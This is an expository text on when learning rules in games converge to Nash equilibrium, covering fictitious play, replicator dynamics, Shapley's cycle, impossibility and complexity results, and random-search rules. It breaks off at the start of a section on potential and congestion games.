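# When learning in games converges from every start: potential games, two-player zero-sum games and their stochastic versions

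## What convergence of learning means in a game

The theory of learning in games studies players who play the same game repeatedly and change their strategies in response to earlier play. Its oldest question is whether such players end up at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. George Brown proposed the best-known procedure, fictitious play, in 1951 as a way to solve games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that it does solve them. Later work found more classes of games in which simple rules reach equilibrium, but also games in which the same rules cycle. No rule of the usual kind, in which players adjust without knowing one another's payoffs, reaches equilibrium in every game. Nearly all the positive theorems use the word "converges", but its meaning differs considerably between them.

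### Games, strategies and equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players. Each player i has a finite set of actions and a payoff function uᵢ that gives a number for every combination of the players' actions. A mixed strategy xᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's actions, and xᵢ(a) is the probability of action a. A pure strategy puts probability one on a single action. A strategy profile x contains one strategy per player, and x₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. For two players with two actions each, a profile is a point in a square whose coordinates are the probabilities that each player chooses their first action.

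Players randomise independently, so the payoff of a mixed profile is an expected value. If vᵢ(a) is player i's expected payoff from action a against x₋ᵢ, then uᵢ(x) = Σₐ xᵢ(a)vᵢ(a), which is linear in the player's own probabilities. The set of best replies, BR(x₋ᵢ), therefore consists of the actions with the highest vᵢ(a) and all mixtures of them. It usually contains one pure strategy, but contains a range of mixtures when two or more actions tie for the highest payoff.

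In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises, mixed if somebody does, and interior if every player gives every action positive probability. It is strict if each player's strategy is the only best reply. A strict equilibrium has to be pure, because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own mixing probabilities. Two drivers choosing a side of the road have two strict equilibria (both left, both right) and a mixed one in which each tosses a coin. In matching pennies two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In the only equilibrium both players show heads or tails with equal probability, so it is not strict.

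### The learning rules

A learning rule (or dynamic) is a fixed procedure by which players change their strategies in response to past play or payoffs. From a given start, it produces a trajectory, which is a path of strategy profiles through the strategy space.

In fictitious play each player keeps count of the others' past actions and plays a best reply to the observed frequencies. Let xₙ be the profile of frequencies after n rounds, and let bₙ₊₁ be the actions that the players choose in reply to it. The new frequencies are (n·xₙ + bₙ₊₁)/(n + 1), or, rearranged,

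xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (bₙ₊₁ − xₙ)/(n + 1).

So every round moves the frequencies a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the way towards a best reply. Best-response dynamics is the same motion in continuous time:

dx/dt ∈ BR(x) − x.

The formula uses ∈ instead of an equals sign because BR(x) can contain many strategies, which makes it a differential inclusion. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) describes fictitious play as an Euler discretisation of this system, meaning that it follows the system in small straight steps. The steps have length 1/(n + 1), so the first n steps add up to roughly ln n + 0.58 units of continuous time. A thousand rounds cover about 7.5 units, and a million rounds only about 14.4.

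Fictitious play and the continuous process move along the same straight line towards b while the best reply stays at one profile b. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the continuous solution as x(t) = (1 − e⁻ᵗ)b + e⁻ᵗx(0). If players in fictitious play choose b in every round from m + 1 to n, their frequencies become (1 − m/n)b + (m/n)xₘ, which is the same line with m/n in place of e⁻ᵗ. The paths differ only where the best reply changes, because fictitious play overshoots there by a step that shrinks as n grows.

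Replicator dynamics comes from biology, where xᵢ(a) is the share of a population that uses a certain behaviour:

dxᵢ(a)/dt = xᵢ(a)·[vᵢ(a) − uᵢ(x)].

Under replicator dynamics, the probability of an action grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. An action with probability zero therefore stays at zero, whereas best-response dynamics can introduce a missing action. This makes every pure profile a rest point of replicator dynamics, even if it is not an equilibrium, so theorems about these dynamics have to start in the interior, where every action has positive probability. Hofbauer and Sigmund list as a standard fact that a rest point is a Nash equilibrium if it is the limit of an interior trajectory.

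Multiplicative weights works in rounds. Each player keeps a score yᵢ(a) for every action, adds the payoff that the action earned or would have earned, scaled by a step size γₙ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

yₙ₊₁(a) = yₙ(a) + γₙvₙ(a),  xₙ₊₁(a) = exp(yₙ₊₁(a)) / Σ_b exp(yₙ₊₁(b)).

This multiplies each probability by exp(γₙvₙ(a)) and rescales the results to sum to one, hence the name. In continuous time the scores obey dy/dt = v, and differentiating the second formula gives the replicator equation.

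Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of learning rules called follow the regularized leader (FTRL). In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) write the rule as choosing the strategy xᵢ that maximises ⟨yᵢ, xᵢ⟩ − hᵢ(xᵢ), where the first term is the cumulative payoff of xᵢ and hᵢ is a convex penalty that pulls play away from pure strategies. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) describes the same rule as a "regularized" best response to the cumulative payoff. The penalty Σₐ x(a) ln x(a) gives multiplicative weights. With half the squared length of x as the penalty, the rule chooses the point of the strategy space nearest to the score vector yᵢ.

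FTRL is a no-regret rule. Regret is the difference between the average payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight and the average payoff the player got. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in continuous time it is at most (max h − min h)/t, whatever the other players do. For multiplicative weights with m actions, the bound is (ln m)/t. Because the bound holds against any opponents, we can infer very little from it about where play goes. They also note that convergent, recurrent and chaotic systems can have equally low regret.

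Gradient play moves each player's strategy a short way in the direction in which that player's own payoff rises fastest. Since payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities, that direction is just the vector of the vᵢ(a), and

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + γₙvₙ),

where Π takes the nearest point of the strategy space. This agrees with FTRL under the squared-length penalty for as long as all probabilities stay positive. After an action has dropped out, the two separate. FTRL goes on adding to the action's score, so a bad action must first make up its accumulated deficit, while gradient play has no such memory and lets it back in as soon as its payoff is high enough.

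### What the word "converges" leaves open

A sequence can converge to a set without converging to any point in it. Bravo and Faure (2013), in *Reinforcement learning with restrictions on the action set*, define convergence to a set A to mean that every limit point of the sequence lies in A. In one of their examples, a three-by-three game, the equilibria form two line segments that meet at a corner. Their theorem guarantees that the frequencies of play approach a connected set of equilibria, but the frequencies could still drift along the segments forever. In a simulation of up to 500,000 rounds, the first player's frequencies did not seem to settle. This matters for payoffs too, since the first player's payoff ranges from 1 to 2 along one of the segments. If the equilibria are isolated points, a sequence with shrinking steps that converges to the set of equilibria must converge to one of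 them, because its limit points form a connected set and a connected set of isolated points has only one member.

Convergence can refer to the last iterate, which is the strategies the players currently use, or to the average iterate, which is the mean of their strategies over all rounds so far. The state of fictitious play is a frequency, so its convergence is convergence of averages. In matching pennies, the frequencies approach one half while each player still plays either heads or tails in every round. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that under FTRL, in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the time averages approach equilibrium, but almost every trajectory of play keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. The average may be enough for a forecaster who cares about long-run totals, but predicting what the players will do next requires the last iterate.

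Theorems also differ in which starts they cover. "From every start" allows no exceptions, while "from almost every start" allows a set of exceptions with volume zero, such as a curve inside a square. Swenson and colleagues prove that in almost every potential game (a game in which one function records the payoff change of every unilateral deviation), best-response dynamics reaches a pure equilibrium from almost every start. A mixed equilibrium is an exception, because a path that begins there can stay forever. It can also stay for any length of time and then leave, since a differential inclusion may have several solutions from one point. In plain fictitious play, the frequencies after round one are at a corner of the strategy space. There are only finitely many corners, so together they have volume zero, and a theorem about almost every start does not guarantee convergence from any particular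 corner.

Convergence with probability one means that the random runs that fail to converge have total probability zero. The randomness arises during play, and the start may be fixed. Different runs may still end in different places. Bravo and Faure simulate a game in which two players always receive the same payoff and have five actions each. The players see only their own payoffs and must pass through a worthless middle action to move between useful actions. One run ended at an equilibrium worth 1 to each player and another at an equilibrium worth 2, and both outcomes are consistent with the probability-one theorem. Convergence with high probability is a weaker claim. Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022), in *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games*, define it to mean that, for a chosen tolerance η, play that starts close enough to the target set reaches it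 with probability at least 1 − η.

Finally, the limit may not be an exact Nash equilibrium. In smoothed versions of best-response dynamics, players choose action a with probability proportional to exp(v(a)/ε), where v(a) is the action's payoff and ε > 0 sets the amount of noise. This is the logit rule, and its resting points are called smoothed equilibria. If one of two actions always pays 1 more than the other, the Nash equilibrium puts probability 1 on the better action, while the smoothed equilibrium puts 0.88 on it at ε = 0.5 and 0.99995 at ε = 0.1. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the smoothed equilibria accumulate at Nash equilibria as ε goes to zero, but at any fixed ε the two generally differ. Multiplicative weights avoids this lasting distortion by applying the same exponential formula to total payoffs. With a constant step γ and equal initial scores, its strategy after n rounds is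 the logit reply to average payoffs with ε = 1/(γn), which shrinks as n grows.

### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium, or of a set, is the collection of starting points from which the rule ends there. A small case shows how basins fit together. Take a single large population whose members meet in pairs and choose between two actions. Two users of action 1 get 3 each, two users of action 2 get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If x is the share using action 1, the replicator equation reduces to

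dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 1).

The share x rises when it is above 1/4 and falls when it is below, so (1/4, 1] is the basin of x = 1 and [0, 1/4) is the basin of x = 0. The boundary point 1/4 is a mixed equilibrium, and any small deviation from it grows. Best-response dynamics has the same boundary here, but infinitely many solutions start from 1/4. One stays there forever, and others stay for some time and then go to 0 or 1.

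With more players or actions, the boundary is larger than a single point. When the strategy space is a square, the boundary is typically a curve of starts from which play converges to a mixed equilibrium. Such a boundary has volume zero, so a theorem can establish convergence to a pure equilibrium from almost every start even when play from some starts does not reach one. An equilibrium or set is a global attractor if its basin is the entire strategy space, so that play converges to it from every start.

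### How a Lyapunov function proves convergence

The equations of a learning rule can seldom be solved, but a Lyapunov function can show convergence without a solution. This is a function V(x) that never decreases along any trajectory and strictly increases outside some set Λ, the hoped-for limit. The direction is a convention, and V can equally be defined to decrease.

Suppose V never increases along a trajectory and strictly decreases outside Λ. The strategy space is closed and bounded, so every trajectory has limit points, and the continuous function V has a minimum. V therefore approaches some value c along the trajectory and equals c at every limit point. Each limit point lies on a solution that stays in the limit set, so V equals c all along that solution. If the limit point were outside Λ, V would strictly decrease along that solution, so every limit point lies in Λ.

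In the population above, the negative of the average payoff 3x² + (1 − x)² is a Lyapunov function. Along the replicator equation, the average payoff changes at the rate 2x(1 − x)(4x − 1)², which is positive except at 0, 1/4 and 1. Every trajectory therefore converges to one of these three points. This argument does not determine which one, and it need not be the one with the highest payoff. From x = 0.2, the average payoff rises from 0.76 to 1 as the population converges to everyone using action 2, although it would be 3 if everyone used action 1.

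Some Lyapunov functions also show how fast learning converges. For best-response dynamics in two-player zero-sum games, Hofbauer and Sigmund report a function V that is zero exactly at equilibrium and satisfies dV/dt = −V, so V(t) = e⁻ᵗV(0) and play converges to the set of equilibria from every start. A quantity that stays constant along each trajectory can rule out convergence, because a trajectory that starts at one value can never reach a state with a different value.

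### From smooth paths to noisy play

Actual play is lumpy and often random. Players draw actions from their mixed strategies and observe the payoffs of those draws instead of expected payoffs. Stochastic approximation is the theory that carries results about the smooth system over to such play. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, extended it to the set-valued systems that best replies produce. The process has the form

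xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + γₙ₊₁·[F(xₙ) + Uₙ₊₁],

where F gives the direction of the smooth system (or one of its permitted directions) and U is noise whose expected value, given everything that has happened so far, is zero. Standard conditions are that the noise has bounded variance, that the step sizes γₙ have an infinite sum, and that their squares have a finite one.

The sum of the steps is the amount of continuous time that the process covers. With steps of 1/n² the total is about 1.64 units, so the process would freeze wherever it was by then, while with steps of 1/n the total is infinite. The sum of the squared steps controls the noise, because the variance that noise can add after round n is at most a constant times the sum of the remaining γ². If the full sum of squares is finite, the remainder goes to zero and later noise cannot push the path far off course. Steps proportional to 1/n^ℓ have an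 infinite sum and a finite sum of squares for ℓ above 1/2 and up to 1. For bounded noise, Benaïm and colleagues require only that the steps have an infinite sum and shrink faster than 1/ln n.

The argument then has three stages. The first joins the points xₙ, spaced by their step sizes, into a continuous path. Over any window of fixed length, the late parts of this path follow some solution of the smooth system ever more closely. The second stage concludes that the path's limit points form an internally chain transitive set, meaning that one can get from any point of the set to any other by following solutions inside it for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps in between. The third finds the chain transitive sets of the smooth system, which has no noise. In the population example, these are the points 0, 1/4 and 1. The whole interval does not qualify, because the flow undoes a tiny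 jump away from 0 before the next jump. A noisy version of the rule with suitable steps therefore converges to one of the three points with probability one.

A Lyapunov function V for the smooth system can also be used to prove convergence of the noisy process if the values of V on Λ contain no interval. Without this condition, small jumps could carry a path from one equilibrium to another against the direction of V, a little at a time. When the condition holds, every chain transitive set lies in Λ, and convergence of the smooth system implies convergence of the noisy process with probability one. Fictitious play without random tie-breaking involves no chance, only the error of taking finite steps, so the conclusion holds for every path.

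The transfer has limits because noise can carry play across a basin boundary, so the starting point need not determine where play ends up. For example, a process that begins at x = 0.2 might end at 1. *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* (2010) covers this situation and the conditions under which play reaches a given attractor with positive probability. Ruling out convergence to the unstable point 1/4 also takes a separate argument.

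The theorem is also hard to apply to multiplicative weights, because it requires a bounded process and the algorithm's scores may not stay bounded. Near a strict equilibrium, the gap between the equilibrium action's score and the other actions' scores grows without limit. The 2022 framework of Mertikopoulos and colleagues ensures boundedness by assuming, roughly, that payoffs never push play steadily outwards from some region in the interior. Equilibria on the boundary, which include all the strict ones, require different methods, and many of the guarantees there hold with high probability instead of probability one.

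The theorem also doesn't cover steps that never shrink. Roth and Sandholm (2012) show that with a small constant step, the process stays close to a solution of the differential inclusion over any finite span, with high probability. The noise never dies out, however long the process runs. If the process is Markov, meaning that its next move depends only on its current state, then choosing ever smaller constant steps concentrates its long-run distribution around states that the smooth system keeps returning to. These states can lie on cycles as well as at equilibria.

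## Shapley's game and why no learning rule works for every game

Robinson's proof for zero-sum games raised the hope that fictitious play would find an equilibrium of any finite game. In 1961 Koichi Miyasawa proved that it does when there are two players with two actions each. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, found a counterexample with two players and three actions each.

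### Fictitious play in Shapley's game

The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff of the player who chooses the column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player earns 1 by matching the column player's number. The column player earns 1 by playing 3 against 1, 2 against 3 or 1 against 2. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3, and each earns 1/3 per round on average.

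Suppose that both players start with action 1 and that an indifferent player keeps the current action. After round 1 the row player has no reason to move, but the column player's best reply to 1 is 3, so round 2 is (1,3). The column player has now shown 1 and 3 once each. The row player is indifferent and stays, and after another (1,3) switches to 3. Play at (3,3) lasts until the row player has chosen 3 more often than 1, when the column player moves to 2. The row player follows to 2, the column player moves to 1, the row player follows again, and play is back at (1,1). Each lap has the same six stops, and play stays at them for the following numbers of rounds:

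| Lap | (1,1) | (1,3) | (3,3) | (3,2) | (2,2) | (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 2 | 29 | 44 | 66 | 98 | 145 | 214 |
| 3 | 315 | 463 | 680 | 998 | 1,464 | 2,147 |

The runs grow because the opponent reacts to a new action only after it has made up the old action's whole lead. From the fifth run on, each run is 3 rounds longer than the sum of the run before it and the run three before it (29 = 19 + 7 + 3). The ratio of successive runs approaches θ ≈ 1.466, the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1, so each lap is eventually θ⁶ ≈ 9.9 times as long as the one before.

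This growth keeps the frequencies from settling. Every run, however late, accounts for about 32% of all rounds played by the time it ends, so it always moves the frequencies by a similar amount. When a run at (1,1) ends, the row player's frequencies are close to (0.41, 0.41, 0.19) and the column player's to (0.59, 0.28, 0.13). When the other runs end, the same numbers appear in a different order, and the frequencies approach a hexagon that does not contain the equilibrium. The continuous-time version cycles too. Shapley proved the same for a class of games with no ties between payoffs, so the cycle doesn't depend on a numerical coincidence.

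In every round of the cycle, one player or the other earns 1. In the long run, each player's average payoff moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, so both do better than at the equilibrium, where each earns 1/3.

Fictitious play can also converge in Shapley's game. If the first round is (1,2), both players always switch in the same round. Play cycles through (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1), the runs settle at three rounds each, and the frequencies approach the equilibrium, though both players earn zero in every round. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, reports that in one representative game of Shapley's class, fictitious play reached equilibrium from about a third of random mixed starts. Simultaneous switching may be part of the reason, since neither player earns anything in three of the nine cells. Fictitious play still missed equilibrium from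 the other two thirds of starts, so it is not a general method.

### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Fictitious play is only one rule, and a better one might get through Shapley's game. But all the rules described so far share a restriction: players react to what the others do without using the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled. In continuous time, an uncoupled rule has the form

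dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

so player i's motion depends on the current profile x and on i's own payoff function uᵢ. If two games give player i the same payoffs, player i moves identically in both.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem concerns families of games in which every game has exactly one equilibrium, where convergence should be easiest. It assumes that F is continuously differentiable and that the matrix of its partial derivatives at the equilibrium has only eigenvalues with negative real parts, so small deviations die out exponentially. They exhibit a game such that, in a family containing it and its near neighbours, every uncoupled rule of this kind fails to converge from some start in at least one game. The theorem does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

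One short version of the proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players have two actions each, and xᵢ is the probability that player i chooses the first. Player i wants to differ from player i + 1 (player 3 from player 1). Player i gets aᵢ for choosing the first action against the second, 1 for choosing the second against the first, and 0 for a match. Player i is indifferent when aᵢ(1 − xᵢ₊₁) = xᵢ₊₁, so in the only equilibrium xᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ). Each player's equilibrium mix thus depends on another player's payoffs. If all the aᵢ equal 1, the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

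If a₃ changes slightly, the equilibrium moves to (y, 1/2, 1/2) with y = a₃/(1 + a₃), and player 1 must stand still there. Player 1's payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled player 1 also stands still at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game. This holds for every y near 1/2, so ∂F₁/∂x₁ = 0 at the original equilibrium. The same reasoning gives ∂F₂/∂x₂ = 0 and ∂F₃/∂x₃ = 0. These three derivatives form the diagonal of the matrix, and the sum of the diagonal equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues therefore add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

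Intuitively, nothing pulls player 1 back to 1/2, because only player 3's payoffs make 1/2 the right value. Best-response dynamics jumps where the best reply changes, so it doesn't meet the smoothness assumption, but it fails in Jordan's game anyway. The theorem also does not rule out uncoupled rules that succeed in special families of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, each player's payoffs determine the other's, so a player who knows their own payoffs knows the whole game.

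### Rules that use everybody's payoffs

A rule with access to all payoffs can do more. In a game with a single equilibrium x̄, the rule dx/dt = x̄ − x converges to it from every start. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) asked whether any rule, however well informed, could work in all games. They allow every deterministic, continuous rule whose motion depends only on the current profile and that stays at any Nash equilibrium where it starts.

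They call a rule Nash convergent if it has a continuous Lyapunov function V that strictly decreases outside the set of equilibria and has a single value on each connected piece of that set. Their theorem is that some games have no Nash-convergent rule, in continuous or in discrete time. It rests on topology and needs no assumption about computation. The game in the proof comes from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens (1986):

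| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six pure profiles are equilibria: (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in one player's action. All mixtures between neighbours are also equilibria, so the equilibria form a closed loop of six segments in the four-dimensional strategy space.

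Suppose a Nash-convergent rule existed for this game. V would then have its lowest value exactly on the loop, and the profiles where V is only slightly higher would form a thin tube around it. After some time T, every trajectory would be inside the tube. The strategy space has no holes, so the loop can shrink continuously to a point within that space. Running the rule for time T on every stage of this shrinking would leave the original loop in place, because its points are equilibria, and move all the later stages into the tube. The loop would then shrink to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because it runs once around the tube. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, an algebraic record of the holes in the region around an attractor.

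This result depends heavily on the definition of convergence. A rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium y, stopping early if it meets another on the way, always ends at an equilibrium, even in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. It still fails the definition because some trajectories start right next to another equilibrium z on the loop and travel to y. V would have to fall along these trajectories, although it has the same value at z and y.

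Chain recurrence describes this failure. A profile is chain recurrent if play starting there can return to it with arbitrarily small jumps, as in the chain transitive sets of stochastic approximation. Under the rule that heads for y, play can go from z to y and then return to z along the loop in tiny jumps, since the rule does not move play on the loop. The profiles between z and y are therefore chain recurrent without being equilibria. For any continuous rule, a 1978 theorem of Charles Conley gives a function that is constant on each connected piece of the chain recurrent set and strictly decreases along play elsewhere. So a rule is Nash convergent whenever equilibria are its only chain recurrent points.

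This matters for players who make occasional small errors, since the errors could carry them round such a circuit repeatedly. But the theorem does not show that every rule has a starting point from which play fails to reach equilibrium in the ordinary sense. The paper's informal summary, that every rule must fail from some starting points, is stronger than what it proves.

The other limit is that the game is degenerate. In a non-degenerate two-player game, no mixed strategy that uses k actions has more than k pure best replies. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and their equilibria are isolated points. In these games, a rule that moves straight toward one equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the players' total possible gain from best-responding, is Nash convergent in the full sense.

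*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) extends the impossibility to a set of games with positive volume by replacing equilibria with ε-equilibria, profiles at which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. According to the paper, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the ε-equilibria of the Kohlberg–Mertens game still form a ring at ε = 0.09, and the hole closes somewhere below 0.12. This version applies only to rules under which players stay put at every ε-equilibrium, even where they could still gain a little, which is a strong requirement. The topological obstacle is therefore weak for ordinary games.

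### Rules that exist but are hard to compute

The rule that heads for an equilibrium is useless as a model of learning, because the players would need to have found the equilibrium already. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, turn this complaint into mathematics. They first separate grades of convergence:

- (A) *Nash convergence*: every trajectory has a limit, and the limit is a Nash equilibrium.
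- (B) *Uniform Nash convergence*: in addition, some Lyapunov function L strictly decreases outside the set of equilibria.
- (C) *Global Nash convergence*: in addition, all equilibria are at rest, and L has a single value on each connected piece of the set of equilibria.

Grade A allows cases in which trajectories link several equilibria in a circle and none is stable. Grade B excludes them. One can make dynamics of grade A or B rest at all equilibria by multiplying their speed by an easily computed factor that is zero exactly at equilibria. The 2023 theorem rules out only grade C, and only in degenerate games.

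Biggar and colleagues then ask for rules that are locally tractable, meaning that one can compute the next step from any profile in time polynomial in the size of the game's description, though the number of steps may be astronomically large. Their results compare complexity classes. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, and PPAD contains those no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. If P and PPAD were equal, one could find equilibria efficiently, which most researchers think unlikely.

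Biggar and colleagues describe two families of rules that achieve grade B in every non-degenerate game. A rule of Type 1 picks one equilibrium z and moves every profile straight towards it. If one could compute the direction of motion efficiently, a single evaluation at any profile would give a line through z. They prove that one can find all equilibria on a given line in polynomial time, so this would be an efficient way to find an equilibrium. A locally tractable rule of Type 1 for all games therefore implies P = PPAD.

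Type 2 gives every equilibrium its own basin of attraction. A non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. Type 2 numbers them by their position along some line and cuts the strategy space with flat walls, perpendicular to the line, through the second, the fourth and so on. Each of the resulting slabs contains one odd-numbered equilibrium. On a wall, play moves towards the equilibrium in that wall. Within a slab, play moves towards the slab's equilibrium, but near a wall this motion blends into the motion on the wall. The walls have zero volume, so play ends at an odd-numbered equilibrium from almost every start.

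Type 2 is hard to compute because it would give a simple test for whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard question. The test is to evaluate the direction of motion at a random profile and check the resulting line for equilibria. If the game has one equilibrium, there are no walls, and the direction points at it. If it has several, the blending bends the direction slightly, and the line almost surely misses them all. A locally tractable rule of Type 2 would therefore imply NP = RP, where NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and RP those that a fast randomised algorithm decides with errors on one side only. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) noted that whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026. If P equalled NP, it would also equal PPAD, and the obstacle to Type 1 would disappear.

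A third result covers every rule of grade B whose Lyapunov function is also locally tractable, however the rule is built. If such a rule worked for all games, finding an equilibrium would amount to following a path along which an easily computed number keeps improving, until the path stops. Problems of that form make up the class PLS. PPAD would then lie inside PLS, so it would equal CLS, the intersection of the two. Researchers broadly believe that PPAD and CLS are different. PPAD = CLS is a weaker conclusion than P = PPAD, but it applies to the standard method of proving convergence, which is to find a Lyapunov function.

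The Impossibility Conjecture states that if a locally tractable Nash-convergent rule exists for every game, then P = PPAD. The converse holds, because rules of Type 1 would be tractable if P = PPAD. The conjecture was still open in February 2026, and Biggar and colleagues explain why the usual kind of proof is unlikely to settle it. Such a proof would use an algorithm that treats the rule as a black box, queries it at polynomially many profiles and computes an equilibrium from the answers. They show that an adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of a standard rule, which the algorithm could have computed without the query. The adversary can then extend these answers to a rule that does converge, by sending every profile outside tiny regions around the queried ones directly to a fixed equilibrium. So if P ≠ PPAD, the queries give the algorithm no useful information.

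Shapley's cycle is a reason to describe games by something other than their equilibria. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes the chain recurrent set of a learning rule as the solution of a game. Simpler combinatorial candidates include sink equilibria, which are groups of pure profiles that play cannot leave through improving moves.

### Random search

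All these obstacles concern deterministic rules. A rule that jumps to a uniformly random profile in every round will eventually come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, but it will not stay there. Stopping is the difficult part, because each player can check only whether their own action is a best reply and so cannot recognise an equilibrium alone.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, solve this with a rule that uses only the last two rounds of play. Each player sees everyone's past actions but knows only their own payoffs. If no player changed action between the last two rounds, and a player's own action is a best reply to the others' actions, that player chooses it again. Otherwise the player picks an action uniformly at random. Once a pure equilibrium has been played twice in a row, everyone repeats it forever. In every finite game with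 a pure equilibrium, play has a positive chance of reaching such a repeated equilibrium within three rounds from any other state, so it eventually does so with probability one.

Without the second round of memory, players can react only to the current actions. No uncoupled rule that stays the same over time then works in all such games, although one does for two players whose best replies to pure actions are always unique. The two-round rule can be slow. In a game with N players, m actions each and a single pure equilibrium, a random round hits the equilibrium with probability 1/mᴺ, and the players then have to hit it again in the next round. This takes roughly 90 rounds with two players and three actions each, and roughly a million with ten players and two actions each.

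Shapley's game has no pure equilibrium, so the players must look for equilibrium frequencies of play. They randomise until the last K rounds exactly repeat the K rounds before them. Each player then checks whether their own frequencies in this K-round block are nearly a best reply to the others' frequencies. If everyone is satisfied, they repeat the block forever. For any bound on payoffs and any ε > 0, there is a K for which each player's frequencies converge with probability one to those of an ε-equilibrium in every finite game whose payoffs are within the bound.

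For two players with three actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the paper's general formula gives a sufficient block length of 120. The chance that 120 random rounds exactly repeat the previous 120 is below one in 10¹¹⁴. In Shapley's game, a block of three rounds is enough because the equilibrium probabilities are all 1/3, but players who know only their own payoffs cannot know this.

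Even when each player's action frequencies converge to an ε-equilibrium, the frequencies of whole action profiles may not, because the repeating block can coordinate actions that players would choose independently in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell make the profile frequencies converge too by letting players occasionally delay their cycle at random. It is harder to make the probabilities with which players choose their next action converge. When ε is small, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time and looks back over a fixed number of rounds can make them converge to an ε-equilibrium in every game. After a long repetition of one action profile, a player cannot distinguish a game in which that profile is the equilibrium from one in which the equilibrium is mixed, if their own payoffs are the same in both. If players instead have a finite memory that they can freeze once the search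 has succeeded, these probabilities converge to an ε-equilibrium with probability one.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had started this line of work with rules in which players test their current behaviour and draw a new one at random when it fails the test. Their regret testing (2006) needs even less information, since players see only their own payoffs. Under this rule, play is close to equilibrium most of the time in any finite two-player game. Play never settles permanently, because players who don't see the others' actions must keep experimenting. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi modified the rule so that the mixed strategies converge to an exact equilibrium with probability one in all but a negligible set of finite games. Their rule has to change over time to achieve this.

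Hart and Mas-Colell describe their procedures as forms of exhaustive search. Players use their payoffs only to decide when to stop, not to choose what to try next, so an attempt close to equilibrium helps them no more than one far from it. The guarantee of convergence fails even under the mild requirement that players never choose the action that is currently worst for them. In Jordan's game, where each player has two actions, this requirement forces them always to play a best reply, and play never reaches the equilibrium.

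## Potential games: convergence to pure equilibria

Shapley's cycle keeps going because each player's gain undoes the other's. In a potential game, such a cycle cannot occur when players move one at a time, because a single function rises whenever any player gains by changing strategy alone. Robert Rosenthal found the standard examples, congestion games, in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in 1996.

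### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

A function P of the players' actions is an exact potential if, for every player i, every pair of actions a and a′ and every choice a₋ᵢ by the others,

uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) = P(a′, a₋ᵢ) − P(a, a₋ᵢ).

A weighted potential allows a positive factor wᵢ on the right-hand side, which may differ between players. An ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction as the deviating player's payoff.

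In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. For example, two drivers might each choose between road A, which takes 2 minutes per car on it, and road B, which takes 3 minutes per car. The table gives driver 1's travel time, driver 2's travel time, and a sum that Rosenthal introduced.

| | Driver 2 on A | Driver 2 on B |
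|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 on A | 4, 4 (sum 6) | 2, 3 (sum 5) |
| Driver 1 on B | 3, 2 (sum 5) | 6, 6 (sum 9) |

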